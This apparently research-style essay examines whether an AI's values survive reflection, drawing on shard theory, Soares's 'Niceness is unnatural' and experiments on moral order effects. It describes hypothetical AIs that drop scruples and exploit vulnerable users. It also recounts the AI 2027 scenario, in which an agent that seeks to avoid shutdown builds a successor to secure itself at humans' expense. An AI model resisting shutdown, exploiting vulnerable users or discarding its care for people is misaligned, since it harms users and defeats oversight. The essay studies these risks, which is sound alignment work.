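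High-level descriptions have fewer variables, so values that were separate at lower levels often merge. Liking Alice and liking Bob turn into liking people. But the merged value remains a means of serving the original ones. If the agent learned that Alice and Bob both run pawnshops and do better in a slump, it would start working to bring about a slump. An ideal agent would remember which values are derived, but Ruthenis thinks people lose track because they never stop learning values, so whatever they think about most gradually becomes what they care about.

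Ngo agreed that an agent with a perfect picture of the world would keep treating the derived value as a means. But real agents have incomplete concepts, and he thinks a higher-level understanding often changes the lower-level concepts it explains. Before Darwin, people had a vague idea that organisms were well fitted to their surroundings, mixed up with their theology. They learned from Darwin's theory that this idea had never been clear, and they replaced it. An agent might likewise replace its idea of honesty as its understanding improves.

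Ruthenis then imagined somebody who wants a particular gear in a large machine to turn once a minute. If she later learned what the whole machine does, he saw no reason for her to want anything different, because her understanding of the gear had been correct all along. Ngo answered that she might find she had cared about whichever gear drives the piston. If repairs keep replacing the gear's atoms, "this particular gear" becomes hard to define, and "the gear that drives the piston" may be much simpler to define. Ruthenis considered this a case of learning what her values were, and compared it to noticing that you have the wrong account number for a friend and then sending the money to the right one.

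Ruthenis and Ngo turned out to disagree less than they had seemed to. Ruthenis claimed that an agent will never want to change a value that conflicts with none of its others and is based on an accurate model of the thing valued. Ngo said he totally agreed, but he still expects values to change. He thinks that most agents strongly prefer simplicity, and that every agent has incomplete concepts and wants clear preferences across many situations. Ruthenis doubts that even people have a strong preference for simplicity. Someone may leave a difficult partner for an easier one, but he thinks people seldom change what they care about for that kind of reason.

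### Values that give no answer when they conflict

Ngo's argument is therefore more promising where values conflict, since clashing rules leave an agent with no procedure for choosing. He expects a highly capable mind to notice parts of its thinking that don't make sense and correct them. Ruthenis replied that people with clashing rules do choose. In his model, such a person has two utility functions that score each possible action, and she takes the action with the highest total. She may hesitate, but one score almost always outweighs the other.

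Ngo denied that this picture fits people who live by rules. Many would pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, but would not push a man into its path to stop it. They may also believe that killing with a lever is no different from killing by hand. These judgments are inconsistent, and the person has no underlying total to consult. Ruthenis answered that one can turn any rule into a utility function by treating it as a forecast of what the agent will do. If the rule assigns probability p to an action, the action's utility is the logarithm of p, plus a constant. Ngo thought this only moved the problem into the choice of probabilities.

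A small calculation supports him. Suppose the assistant's honesty gives it a 1 in 1,000 chance of lying when nothing else is at stake, and its tact gives it a 1 in 3,000 chance of saying something hurtful. A user then asks a question that it can answer only with a lie or a hurtful truth. Adding the two utilities and converting back to probabilities gives a 75% chance of a lie. If the chance of an ordinary lie were 1 in 10,000 instead, the chance of a lie here would be only 23%. The two versions of the assistant would be almost impossible to tell apart in ordinary conversation, since both tell the truth at least 99.9% of the time. Training would therefore do little to settle the small difference between them, even though it determines which answer the assistant is more likely to give in the hard case.

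Wei Dai asked Ngo why this calls for a remedy, since people constantly go with whichever value feels stronger at the moment, and what it would mean for values not to "make sense". One possible answer is that the strength of a feeling depends on how someone describes the choice. As an example of how inconsistent ordinary judgment can be, Zhao's *Can Moral Anti-Realists Theorize?* notes that people tend to see a policy as safe when told it has a 90% chance of success and as risky when told it has a 10% chance of failure. An AI that runs as thousands of copies would meet the same conflict under many descriptions. Some copies would tell the comforting lie and others would correct it, which serves neither honesty nor tact.

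That gives the agent a reason, by its own values, to settle its conflicts in advance, but no reason to have fewer values. The assistant could decide to put honesty first in medical matters and tact first at funerals, add exceptions as they come up, and end with a longer goal than it started with. Ngo's argument from clear preferences to a short goal also requires the agent to prefer simplicity, and Ruthenis disputes that it would.

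### Deleting values that never decide anything

Ruthenis allows for one kind of simplification, which he illustrates with the psychopath described in the previous section. An agent can delete a value that always loses to its other values. If a value sometimes wins, the agent can keep it for only those cases. In general, he expects agents to look for versions of their values that take less computation but lead to the same actions in every situation.

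This *pruning rule* resembles the survival condition of the previous section, which also drops a value that never changes a decision, because such a value saves no bits. The two differ over values that change very few decisions. Under the survival condition, the assistant dropped the refusal to help kill when its record held 10,000 decisions, whereas the pruning rule keeps any value that changes even one. All six values changed at least one of the 10,000 decisions, so an agent that wants its actions to stay the same would keep all six, however long they are and however few decisions they change.

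Some values would survive in an altered form. The aim of keeping users' trust already leads the assistant to answer honestly in most cases, so pruning could leave a value of honesty that applies only when a lie would please the user and never be discovered. That version takes less computing, because the assistant can ignore it most of the time, but it probably takes more words to state, because the goal has to specify when honesty applies.

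Weak values can also survive by breaking ties. The psychopath would always lose money and power by acting on his wish, so it never breaks a tie. But an agent with a faint concern for strangers will sometimes face two options that are equally good in every other respect, and the concern then decides between them. The agent would have to keep that concern in order to go on acting as it does now.

The rule is weak because "always" covers only the situations the assistant has already faced. Suppose the assistant has only ever answered questions, so it has never had anything to gain from a person in distress. Its reluctance to exploit such people has never changed an answer, because obedience and trust led to the same ones, and the assistant deletes it. Its developers then allow it to sell things. A grieving user asks it to book a series of expensive sessions with a medium, and would be grateful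 for them. Obedience is a reason to make the booking and trust is no reason to refuse, so only the deleted value would have made the assistant hesitate.

If the rule had required the value to lose or make no difference in every possible situation, the assistant could not have deleted it, because a situation like this one was always possible. But the assistant could then delete almost nothing. If the rule covers only past decisions, the agent is as vulnerable to situations missing from its record as it is under the survival condition. Ruthenis refers to what the agent predicts, which falls between these two versions and makes the result depend on the agent's foresight.

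Before deleting a value, a far-sighted agent would compare the effort it would save with what it might lose. Say an AI places a value of 1 on people's welfare, but protecting people has always meant giving up 100 in value from its other goals, so it has never protected anyone. If it expects a 5% chance of one day becoming so powerful that protecting them means giving up only 0.1, deleting the concern has an expected loss of 0.05 × 0.9, or 0.045. That loss is small, but deleting the concern would also save almost no computation, because the agent can ignore it most of the time. An agent that foresees big changes in its options therefore has good reason to keep values that are currently outweighed, but one that doesn't foresee them may delete a value shortly before it would have mattered.

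### The written goal and the values beneath it

Ruthenis doubted that a summary replaces the values it summarises, and so did a commenter on *Value systematization*. The commenter held that writing down a simplified rule leaves a person's values unchanged, and called the rule a map and the values the territory.

Another commenter saw the same gap in many people who call themselves strict utilitarians. They seemed to him to consist of a somewhat confused verbal part that conflicts with the other parts and sometimes suppresses them. He preferred a picture from neuroscience in which the brain holds goals at many levels, from keeping warm to owning a coat, and constantly adjusts each level to fit the ones above and below. On this view, systematization is not a separate process. Ngo replied that some people systematize far more than others who are just as intelligent, so this constant adjustment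 can't be the whole explanation. The commenter also suspected that current AI systems resemble the intuitive process more than the deliberate one.

If the map objection is right, what an AI writes about itself is poor evidence of which values it has lost. Values it left out of its summary should still show in cases the summary doesn't cover, and perhaps in some where it follows the summary only reluctantly. The objection is strongest while the AI keeps the same weights. It is weaker when the AI designs a successor and gives it only the written goal, because the old values can then influence the successor only through what the first AI thought to write down.

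### Values that steer reflection

In shard theory, an agent's current values influence its decisions about whether to keep them. Turner, who developed the theory with Pope, argues that thoughts about one's own future thinking are a kind of decision, and that the shards active at the time steer them like any other decision. When a person considers spending another hour on an essay, her choice may depend on how much she cares about learning, her own wellbeing and her friends' opinion. Similarly, if an agent's honesty shard is active while it considers giving up honesty, that shard would influence the decision.

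Turner's example of a value is a love of candy, made up of thousands of small dispositions. One makes a person reach for candy she sees, another makes her plan to get some when she is hungry, and a third makes her mouth water at the word. She would still value candy without the third, or if several of the others became stronger or weaker. Whether candy remains a priority depends on whether she keeps roughly the same concept of it, how strongly the dispositions act, how many kinds of situation they act in, and how often those situations arise. Turner says it also depends on how the value affects her reflection, a question he found more complicated and left for later.

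Breadth and frequency also protect a value here, but by giving it influence instead of saving bits as they did in the previous section. The difference matters most for honesty, which got almost no credit under the survival condition because trust already predicted most honest answers. In Turner's account, this overlap doesn't count against honesty, because a disposition that acts whenever the assistant asserts something will probably also act while the assistant reasons about its goals. Tact also does better in this account. Its many small parts take thousands of bits to state, but an agent can lose a good number of them and still be tactful.

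Values that are active only in narrow situations are more at risk of being removed. Turner imagines a man who is kind everywhere except in one holiday home, where he becomes abusive towards his wife. If he knows about the pattern, then while he is elsewhere he will avoid the house and try to get rid of the tendency, because he is planning with his widely active values while the narrow one is inactive. Turner intends this as reassurance, since the narrow disposition is bad. But an assistant that mostly pursues sales could just as easily plan around its scruples about people in distress while no such person is present to activate them.

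Pope adds that agents have preferences about their own preferences. In an interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk, he said that people want to go on being good, but wouldn't mind a pill that made them better at one programming language than another. He thinks such attitudes come partly from other people's approval and partly from people using their preferences about preferences to examine those same preferences. An agent might then keep a value it rarely uses because the values it uses more often give it a reason to. For example, the assistant could keep its refusal to help kill through a month when nobody asks for such help, because it wants to be trustworthy.

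Ngo finds shard theory broadly compatible with his own view, but thinks discussions of it neglect how much the balance of power among shards can shift. Some shards may form coalitions that leave others with almost no influence, as happens to honesty in the new utilitarian. So he is sceptical when people cite shards to argue that the risk from AI is very low. Turner's account allows for such coalitions. It relies on examples from human life and includes no measurements of how AI systems reflect.

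The accounts lead to different predictions for the same assistant:

| Kind of value | Survival condition | Pruning rule | Shard theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare but decisive (refusing to help kill) | Drops it if the record is short or the goal has little room | Keeps it, active only in those cases | Keeps it if it, or a value that endorses it, is active during reflection |
| Frequent, but another value predicts most of its effects (honesty) | Drops it or keeps it according to the few cases where the two differ | Keeps it for those few cases | Keeps it, because it acts widely |
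| Frequent but hard to state (tact) | Drops it unless the record is long and the goal has room | Keeps it | Keeps it, perhaps with some parts missing |
| Often active but always losing | Drops it | Deletes it | Lets it weaken, unless it wins during reflection |

An experiment on honesty could most clearly separate the survival condition from shard theory. Researchers could train two models that are equally honest in ordinary use, but make a second value predict the honest answers better in one model than in the other. Each model would then summarise its own values. The survival condition predicts that honesty would be missing more often from the summaries of the model where the second value was the better predictor, while shard theory predicts little difference between the models.

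### Whether simplicity makes a moral view truer

A moral philosopher might object that an agent should simplify its values, as scientists simplify their theories, because a simpler account is more likely to be true. Zhao argues that this reasoning, as used in moral philosophy, depends on *moral realism*. He defines moral realism broadly as the view that there are moral truths in a demanding sense of truth, including truths that depend on people's minds.

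Realists can use probabilities to defend simplicity. Take ten kinds of act, such as injuring people and breaking promises, each either wrong or permissible. If separate duties govern them, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible combinations, and only one matches the moral facts. If a single feature, such as causing suffering, makes acts wrong, and there are 20 candidate features, there are only 20 possible combinations. If the combinations on each view are equally likely, the moral facts are about 51 times as probable on the single-feature view. A realist should then prefer that view unless separate duties seemed at least 51 times as plausible to begin with. If moral intuitions are often mistaken, she may prefer it even when it contradicts some of them.

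Someone who thinks there are no moral truths can't argue this way, and Zhao finds the alternatives weak. Simple theories aren't always easier to use, since people judge most everyday cases without effort, while a utilitarian may need long calculations. Another alternative is to reject any moral distinction that no deeper principle explains, such as one based on skin colour. But most people accept some such distinctions, like the one between drowning a person and failing to rescue him, and every justification has to end somewhere. Someone could still just prefer a unified theory, but Zhao thinks it would be wrong to condemn other people on the basis of a taste they don't share.

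Zhao's argument is about what people can justify, so it doesn't predict what an AI will do. But it is relevant to Wei Dai's suggestion that people treat intuitions that don't fit a pattern as mistakes. An intuition can only be mistaken if there is something for it to be wrong about, so an agent that regards its values simply as what it cares about has no reason to correct the ones that don't fit. Zhao similarly concludes that anti-realists may resolve the occasional contradiction but must leave most of their moral judgments alone.

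An agent that is unsure of its own values, however, could treat its past reactions as evidence about them and favour a simple guess for the realist's reason. Ruthenis described the owner of the gear as such an agent, with a hidden value and several guesses about what it is. The agent would still have to find a simple value plausible in advance. An AI that knew its training had rewarded many different things over millions of episodes would have good reason to expect a complicated one.

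### Referring to values without listing them

An agent may also be able to adopt an explicit goal without deciding which values belong in it. The goal could be "bring about whatever my present values, properly understood, would favour". This short goal covers all six of the assistant's values without listing them, just as a will can leave someone "the contents of the house" without an inventory. It depends on the much longer record of those values in the assistant's weights.

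*AI 2027*, a scenario of AI development from April 2025, includes a version of this case. An AI called Agent-4 has a complicated mixture of drives, such as continuing AI research, growing in knowledge and influence, and avoiding shutdown. It has to design its successor, Agent-5, before it has worked out what those drives amount to. It puts off most of the philosophical questions and builds Agent-5 around the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4.

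A reader asked the scenario's writers when Agent-4 lost the principles it must have absorbed from human writing, such as not killing everyone. He thought that if Agent-4 still had so much soul-searching to do, killing all the humans might turn out to be a mistake by its own standards. The writers replied that they were very uncertain. They had depicted a grim outcome in which any concern for humans was too weak to matter, but they found it quite plausible that Agent-4 would care enough to keep almost everyone alive.

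Deferral protects some values better than others. If an agent cares about an outcome, such as people being well off, a successor that gathers resources now can still bring it about later. Deferral is riskier for a value that restricts how the agent acts, because the successor may violate it in the meantime. If Agent-5 kills people while making the world safe for Agent-4, and Agent-4 later finds that it objected to killing, it can't undo the deaths. To preserve such a value, the agent has to give its successor the restriction at the start, or tell it to avoid anything irreversible until the open questions about its values are answered.

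An agent might also never settle on a single goal. *AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025) describes two kinds of compromise between goals. In a *weighted compromise*, the AI balances several goals in every situation. In an *if-else compromise*, it pursues one goal under certain conditions and another otherwise. The assistant's values could survive in either form, and the if-else compromise suits values that apply only in certain situations, such as the refusal to help kill.

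Training may weaken some intended values before the AI can preserve them. Kokotajlo offers several hypotheses, about which he is very uncertain, and in one of them some of the developers' principles stick in training and others don't. Learning never to threaten users with death doesn't make a model less helpful, so that principle may stick. A model that takes seriously its duty to refuse work on unethical schemes may score worse on helpfulness, so training may weaken that duty. An agent that keeps its values as they are will keep whatever values remain after training. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, who worked on the scenario, says that any specific prediction of the agent's goal is unlikely to be right because the exact goal is hard to guess in advance.

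Whether an agent's current values survive also depends on how its deferred goal is worded. If the goal refers to the values the agent has now, the agent needs to keep a faithful record of them, for instance by storing a copy of its present weights. If the goal refers to whatever the agent will value after years of reflection, the agent can lose values along the way and still follow its goal exactly, because the goal no longer includes them.

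## The case that the result depends on how the agent settles its conflicts

An agent that reviews its own values needs a procedure for handling those that clash, and two agents with the same values could use different procedures. The alignment researcher Nate Soares thinks the procedure may matter more than how strong the values are. He wrote *Niceness is unnatural* in reply to people who hope that an AI trained among other agents, and rewarded for treating them well, would come to value kindness for its own sake. Soares mostly argues that training may never produce such kindness, but he also claims that any kindness an AI did acquire would probably not survive reflection. Once an agent starts to notice and remove its inner conflicts, small differences in how it removes them can lead to very different final goals.

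### Three examples

Soares imagines a person who loves making snide remarks about people outside her group but has a slight doubt about it. When she reflects, the doubt grows until she flinches from being snide. Her enjoyment was at first far stronger than her doubt, so Soares concludes that the strength of a feeling is poor evidence of whether it will win once the agent gets better at reflecting.

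The doubt has an advantage here because it is about the habit itself. She enjoys mocking people but may not want to keep enjoying it, and Pope's point about preferences over preferences would explain why the doubt counts for more. The doubt may also have more support than she notices. If she cares about fairness and wants to be decent, those values support it, and someone who knew her well could have predicted that she would reform. In that case the example shows only that a faint feeling can have strong support.

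His next example is an AI that is kind when it thinks about particular people but reaches ruthless conclusions when it thinks about game theory in the abstract. On reflection, it decides that the game theory is right and replaces its kindness with other tools that serve the same purpose, perhaps a reputation for honesty or reasoning that others can easily inspect. These tools give the AI a reason to treat people well only while those people can reward or punish it.

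Ruthenis's argument implies that an AI that values kindness for its own sake should refuse this change. The example therefore works only if the kindness is inactive while the AI decides. This is possible if the kindness is active only when the AI is thinking about particular people, just as the abusive side of Turner's man is inactive while he plans to avoid the holiday home.

In the last example, an AI finds that its niceness affects its decisions only when a smiling person is in front of its camera. People have similar gaps. Many would rescue a child drowning in front of them but do little for distant children. A person who notices the gap may decide to care about distant children too. The AI might instead conclude that a concern which depends on what the camera shows makes no sense, and discard it.

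Soares grants that all these specific examples are implausible. He uses them to argue that a small change in how an agent reflects can greatly change what it does. He also mentions people who read a few philosophy books and then commit completely to religion or nihilism.

### Widening or discarding the same concern

The assistant's concern for people in distress might or might not survive. Suppose it now works for a lender. It won't talk a frightened user into an expensive loan, but it readily writes advertisements for the same loan and sends them to people who have just missed a rent payment. It later compares the two kinds of decision and finds that the people differ only in whether they were talking to it.

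The agent could treat its refusals as evidence of something it cares about, work out that the common feature is vulnerability, and stop sending the advertisements. Or it could treat its readiness to advertise as its real view and the refusals as a quirk, and start pressing frightened users to borrow. Moral philosophers reason in both ways, extending some judgments to similar cases and dismissing others that depend on an irrelevant detail.

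A small difference in how the assistant weighs its past judgments might change the outcome. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it remembers 50 refusals and 950 advertisements. Widening the concern means admitting that it was wrong 950 times, and discarding it means admitting that it was wrong 50 times. If the assistant simply counts, it discards the concern. But it may give the refusals more weight because it felt strongly about them and hardly thought about the advertisements. If each refusal counts as much as 20 advertisements, the refusals together count as much as 1,000 advertisements, which is more than 950, so the assistant widens the concern. If each refusal counts as much as 18, the total is only 900, and the assistant discards the concern.

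The assistant began with the same values and the same record in both cases. If it widens the concern, a value that affected 50 of these decisions would now affect all 1,000, so reflection can give a context-bound value more influence than it had before. The survival condition could not produce that result from this record, because it favors goals that predict past decisions, and the widened concern mispredicts 950 of them.

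The calculation also limits Soares's claim, because small differences in procedure matter only when a conflict is nearly balanced. The outcome changes when the weight crosses 19, so an assistant that gave each refusal the weight of 100 advertisements could change its procedure considerably and still widen the concern. Soares does not show that most conflicts are nearly balanced. He does, however, expect AI minds to work very differently from human ones, and large differences in procedure matter for many more conflicts.

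An agent can also leave both sets of decisions unchanged, as Ruthenis's agent presumably would. The assistant would go on protecting the people it talks to and advertising to the others, and would have to accept that it can't justify treating them differently. So Soares's argument applies only to agents that want to remove such inconsistencies. He thinks a trained AI is likely to want this, because its goals will be a makeshift collection of things that happened to correlate with reward.

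### Whether order changes the principles people accept

Researchers can easily vary one detail of the procedure, the order in which someone considers things. If people keep the first moral system that fits well enough, as Wei Dai suggested, that order could decide which principles they end up with.

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) tested a small version of this idea. They recruited philosophers, academics from other fields and non-academics online. The philosophers included 91 people with a doctorate in philosophy who specialised in ethics or claimed competence in it. Everyone judged pairs of moral cases, in varying order. One pair came from the trolley problem in the previous section and consisted of diverting the trolley (*Switch*) and pushing a man into its path (*Push*).

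The order in which people read these cases changed how they judged them. Among philosophers, 73% rated the two actions as equally good or bad when they read Push first, compared with 54% when they read Switch first. People who had just condemned the push tended to condemn the switch too, but most people who had just approved of the switch went on to condemn the push.

The participants then answered a question about the *doctrine of double effect*, the principle that harming someone as a means to a good result is worse than harming someone as a foreseen side effect. This principle would explain why pushing is worse than switching. In *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012), Schwitzgebel reports that 62% of the philosophers who had read Switch first endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who had read Push first. He thinks that the order influenced how some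 of them judged the cases, and that they then chose a principle that justified their judgments.

The gap grew when the researchers also varied the order of a second pair of cases about moral luck, such as whether a drunk driver who hits a child is more to blame than one who hits a tree. Moral luck has no direct connection with the doctrine of double effect. But when both pairs came in the order that encouraged people to draw distinctions, 70% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine, compared with 28% when both were reversed. Among those with doctorates and a background in ethics, the figures were 62% and 29%.

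The effect on principles was inconsistent even in this first study. Order influenced the philosophers' views on double effect and on moral luck, but not on whether harmful acts are worse than harmful omissions. Non-philosophers showed the opposite pattern.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, tried to repeat the results in 2015 with 497 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 who had graduate degrees in other subjects. Half of the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering each case and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other versions of the case. Some participants read a version in which the victim is dropped through a trapdoor by a lever instead of being pushed.

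The order of the cases again affected how participants rated them. Across all participants, 45% rated Push and Switch equally when Push came first, compared with 24% when Switch came first. The researchers found no sign that the delay reduced this effect, or that the effect was smaller among philosophers who knew the trolley problem, claimed expertise in it, or said they already had a stable opinion.

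The effect of order on the doctrine of double effect did not appear again:

| Philosophers who answered | Endorsed the doctrine after the order that favours distinctions | Endorsed it after the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| 2012, varying the trolley cases | 62% | 46% |
| 2012, varying trolley and moral luck cases | 70% | 28% |
| 2015, varying the trolley cases | 59% | 62% |

The second study was large enough to rule out an effect as big as the original 16 points. Its margin of error runs from a 6-point effect in the expected direction to a 12-point effect in the opposite one. But the 2015 questionnaire differed from the original. It had no moral luck cases, and participants judged two unrelated cases about risk between the trolley cases and the question about the doctrine. Only 66 philosophers took a version close to the original without knowing about such research, which is too few for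 a useful comparison.

Another result from 2015 suggests that the cases a person has just read can still affect her principles. Of the philosophers who had just imagined pushing a man to his death, 22% said that it is better to harm someone face to face than impersonally, compared with 32% of those who had read the trapdoor version.

It is also unclear what the shifts reveal about philosophers' settled views. Rini, in *How not to test for philosophical expertise*, points out that most philosophers have seen these cases before, so they could have repeated their usual answers. Those who shifted may have had no considered judgment to repeat. But the philosophers who reported stable opinions in 2015 shifted as much as the others, which counts against this explanation, although people may be reluctant to call their professional opinions unstable.

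Part of the effect may be reasonable. *Let's not get ahead of ourselves* lists competing explanations, including that people update their beliefs on new evidence when they read the first case, and that they apply its causal structure to the second. An agent that learned from each case in this way might reach the same principles regardless of the order of the cases, once it had considered enough of them.

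The direction of the shifts also limits how far they support Soares. *Order effects in moral judgment* (2012) argues that order affects only judgments of actions that people normally accept, and only just after they have judged an action unacceptable. People condemn the push about equally in either order, but they approve of the switch less after judging the push. If conflicts between values worked this way, an agent's firmest objections would be fairly safe, and the order in which it reflected would mainly affect its more tentative judgments.

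All these experiments measured opinions within a single questionnaire, and a philosopher who endorses a principle may later reject it. An AI might not get the chance to reconsider, so an order effect could become permanent if the AI writes down the principle it happens to favour and passes it on to a successor, or if developers train it on its conclusions.

### Whether order affects language models

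Language models also respond to morally irrelevant details of presentation. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) asks models which of two situations is morally worse, and shows each pair in both orders because earlier work found that models favour certain positions in a list. It notes that researchers have not settled whether such effects are larger in models than in people.

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) tests a wider range of changes, using everyday dilemmas from Reddit. Small changes of wording had limited effects on whom the models blamed. Retelling a dilemma from another point of view mattered more, as did changing the format, for example by asking for the verdict before the explanation instead of after it. The unstable verdicts were mostly in cases that were already borderline. We would expect this if procedure matters mainly where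 the considerations are nearly balanced, as with the assistant's advertisements.

Both papers measure verdicts on individual cases. Soares's claim is about what an agent comes to value after working through many cases, so a closer test would give copies of one model the same cases in different orders and then ask each copy to state its principles. The test could borrow methods from *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025), which uses 640 trolley-style dilemmas, varies whether a model gives its reasoning before or after its decision, and has a second model classify the moral reasons. The second model's labels agree well with human labels.

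Researchers could also test directly whether a model widens a concern or discards it, by showing the model pairs of its own decisions that differ only in whether the affected person was part of the conversation, and asking it to make them consistent. If models nearly always widened the concern, even when the prompts and the order of the decisions varied, Soares's worry would be weaker for that value. Researchers would also need to check what the model did afterwards, because its answers would show only what it says about its values.

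### A basin around niceness

A reader who had reviewed most of the posts on shard theory replied to Soares that niceness could be contingent and still be achievable through training. He agreed that it won't appear by default. But he thought it could have a *basin of attraction*, a range of starting points from which an agent ends up nice. Training would then only have to bring the AI into that range.

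He also thought the evolutionary history mattered less than Soares suggested. Human kindness arose under peculiar conditions, but those conditions now affect people only through the way their minds work. Engineers who understood how human social instincts work could try to build something similar without repeating evolution. If empathy requires a mind that represents others with the same machinery it uses for itself, as Soares suspects, developers have learned something about how to design the system. The reader wanted an AI that cares about other agents for their own sake, which is a more modest aim than copying everyday human niceness, but he still counted it as one of the hard parts.

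On reflection, he gave an answer close to Ruthenis's, that an agent that values altruism and approves of valuing it will avoid settling its other conflicts in ways it can see would damage its altruism. He conceded that there is a risky period between the agent acquiring the value and endorsing it. Turner also treats it as an open question how to connect a value to an agent's picture of itself so that other shards don't remove it. Soares is unimpressed by what shard theory has offered on this so far, because an agent that discovers it has shards still has to decide what to do about them.

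A basin is compatible with the sensitivity Soares describes. Suppose an agent endorses its kindness to some degree between 0 and 1, and each round of reflection doubles the distance between that degree and a threshold of 0.3. An agent that starts at 0.35 moves to 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and then 1. An agent that starts at 0.25 falls to 0.2, 0.1 and then 0. These agents end at opposite extremes even though they started only 0.1 apart. But an agent that starts at 0.9 keeps its kindness even if a different way of reflecting raises the threshold to 0.4, a change that would make the agent at 0.35 lose its kindness.

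The disagreement is then about how wide the basin is and whether training can put an AI well inside it. Nobody has measured either. The reply implies that, besides making kindness strong or frequent, developers can aim to have the AI reflect on its kindness and come to approve of it before the AI can change itself.

### Loss or uncertainty

Soares predicts that an AI's good properties "likely get shredded under reflection", but his examples support a weaker claim, that an outside observer can't infer an agent's final goals from its present values without knowing how it reflects. This applies to bad values as much as to good ones. In his first example, the value that disappears is the pleasure of being snide. An AI that had learned to seem trustworthy when it wasn't might likewise give up the habit because of a slight discomfort with it.

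Uncertainty about the outcome supports a prediction of loss only if few of the possible outcomes are good, which Soares argues in the rest of his essay. Kind agents can differ in how far they adopt other people's aims, how long they stay patient, how they guard against people who exploit their kindness, and which kinds of cheating they notice. A very different mind would probably differ from humans in these ways, and Soares thinks people would seldom call the result nice.

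The number of conflicts matters too. If kindness has to survive ten conflicts and has a 90% chance in each, it has about a 35% chance of surviving them all. But this assumes that the conflicts are independent. An agent that endorses its kindness would tend to settle all ten in favour of kindness, while one that distrusts feelings would tend to settle them all against it. If one such attitude decided every conflict, and had a 90% chance of favouring kindness, then kindness would still have a 90% chance of surviving them all.

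The prediction of loss is therefore strongest if a good outcome has to match human kindness in detail, because then almost any change in the settings counts as a loss. It is weaker if the AI only has to keep caring about people to some degree, though researchers dispute whether a small amount of care would be enough. Uncertainty alone is a problem for developers. They may know that the assistant protects frightened users today, but they can't tell whether it will later protect more people or none unless they know how it will settle the conflict with its advertisements.

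## Whether values that are hard to put into words are left out

Wei Dai argues that people can reason explicitly only about values they have put into symbols. The same may be true of an agent that settles conflicts between its values by reasoning, since it has to represent those values to reason about them. A value without a symbol can't be a premise, so it has no effect on the conclusion, even if it strongly affects the agent's everyday behavior. If the conclusion becomes the agent's explicit goal, the goal will lack that value even though the agent never decided against it.

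A value can fail the survival condition, as tact did, or it can be lost because the agent never considers it. A longer record would have brought tact back, but it doesn't help in the second case.

Training could add to the effect if it rewards an AI for describing its intentions accurately, which Ngo discusses in *Value systematization*. Suppose an assistant has to tell a user that his business plan won't work. It could list the faults, or it could raise them gently, in an order that depends on how he takes each one. Suppose also that it first describes what it intends to do, and that its description proves accurate 95% of the time for the list and 70% of the time for the gentle version. If only accurate descriptions earn reward, the list earns about 36% more on average. This reward acts on the disposition itself, so the assistant could lose some of its tact without ever writing down a goal.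 Developers could cancel the effect by also rewarding the assistant for how users feel afterwards.

### What happens when people explain their preferences

People's preferences can change when they try to explain them. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) compared 49 college students' preferences among strawberry jams with experts' ratings. Students who analysed why they felt as they did agreed less with the experts than students who did not. In a second study, 243 students considered which courses to take, and those who analysed their reasons again agreed less with expert opinion.

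Disagreeing with experts about jam isn't a mistake, though, if you like the jam you chose. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) raised this objection to the earlier work in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, and had participants judge their own choices in a new experiment. They showed 43 female students five posters: a Monet, a Van Gogh, a cartoon of animals in a balloon, and two photographs of cats with captions. About half wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, while the others wrote about their studies and career plans. All of them then rated the posters and privately chose one to take home.

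Of the students who had written about their studies, 95% took one of the two paintings, compared with 64% of those who had given reasons. An experimenter phoned them about three and a half weeks later to ask whether they still had the poster, whether they had hung it up, and how much they liked it. The students who had given reasons were less satisfied. Both groups had liked their posters equally when they chose them, so the difference must have developed afterwards.

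Wilson and colleagues explain this by suggesting that people give the reasons that are easiest to put into words. Someone may like a Monet without knowing why. When she looks for reasons, she may find it easiest to say that some of the colours are unpleasant and that a haystack is a dull subject, and she then adopts the opinion those reasons support. Over the next few weeks the reasons fade, she goes back to judging pictures in her usual way, and she regrets the choice she based on them.

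The experiment was small, and the difference in choices comes to about seven people. Bad choices also can't fully explain the lower satisfaction, because students who gave reasons and still took a painting were less satisfied than those who took one without giving reasons. *Deliberation decreases the likelihood of expressing dominant responses* offers another interpretation, that deliberation weakened an immediate feeling that was a good guide to the decision. If so, the values most at risk are those that act through immediate reactions, including some that are easy to state. For example, the assistant's refusal to help kill can be stated in a few words, but it could be at risk if it works mainly as an immediate aversion.

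Earlier work gives a little support to the explanation based on words. Wilson and colleagues report that people who knew little about politics changed their political attitudes after analysing their reasons, but knowledgeable people did not, because the reasons they thought of agreed with one another and with their existing views. A language model has read a great deal about tact, so it might resemble the knowledgeable group.

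The students' original tastes also came back. This fits the objection, described earlier, that writing down a simplified rule leaves a person's values as they were. It is less reassuring for an AI, because the tastes took time to return. If the AI designed a successor while it was still guided mainly by the reasons it could easily state, or if developers trained it on those reasons, the original values might never return.

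### Principles people follow without being able to state them

People's moral judgments can also follow principles they can't state. In *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment* (2006), Cushman, Young and Hauser asked people to rate pairs of dilemmas that differed in one respect, then to justify the difference in their ratings. Most could explain why they judged a harmful act more harshly than a harmful omission, but most could not explain why they judged harm used as a means more harshly than harm foreseen as a side effect. If they had written down their principles, they would usually have left out this second one, known as the doctrine of double effect.

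The results for physical contact followed a third pattern. People could often name it as the difference between two cases, but many then declined to endorse it as morally relevant. An agent that puts a value into words can therefore still reject it after examining it. A value the agent has never stated may escape that examination and keep influencing its decisions, as long as the agent doesn't replace its dispositions with its conclusions.

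People can also give fluent explanations that are false. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* describes a 2005 experiment in which Johansson and colleagues asked people which of two photographed faces was more attractive, then handed them the chosen photograph and asked them to explain their choice. Sometimes the experimenters had secretly swapped the photographs, and people could explain why they had preferred a face they had rejected. *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time* mentions a similar experiment with jams, and concludes that people seem to lack direct access to their reasons and infer them from their past choices instead.

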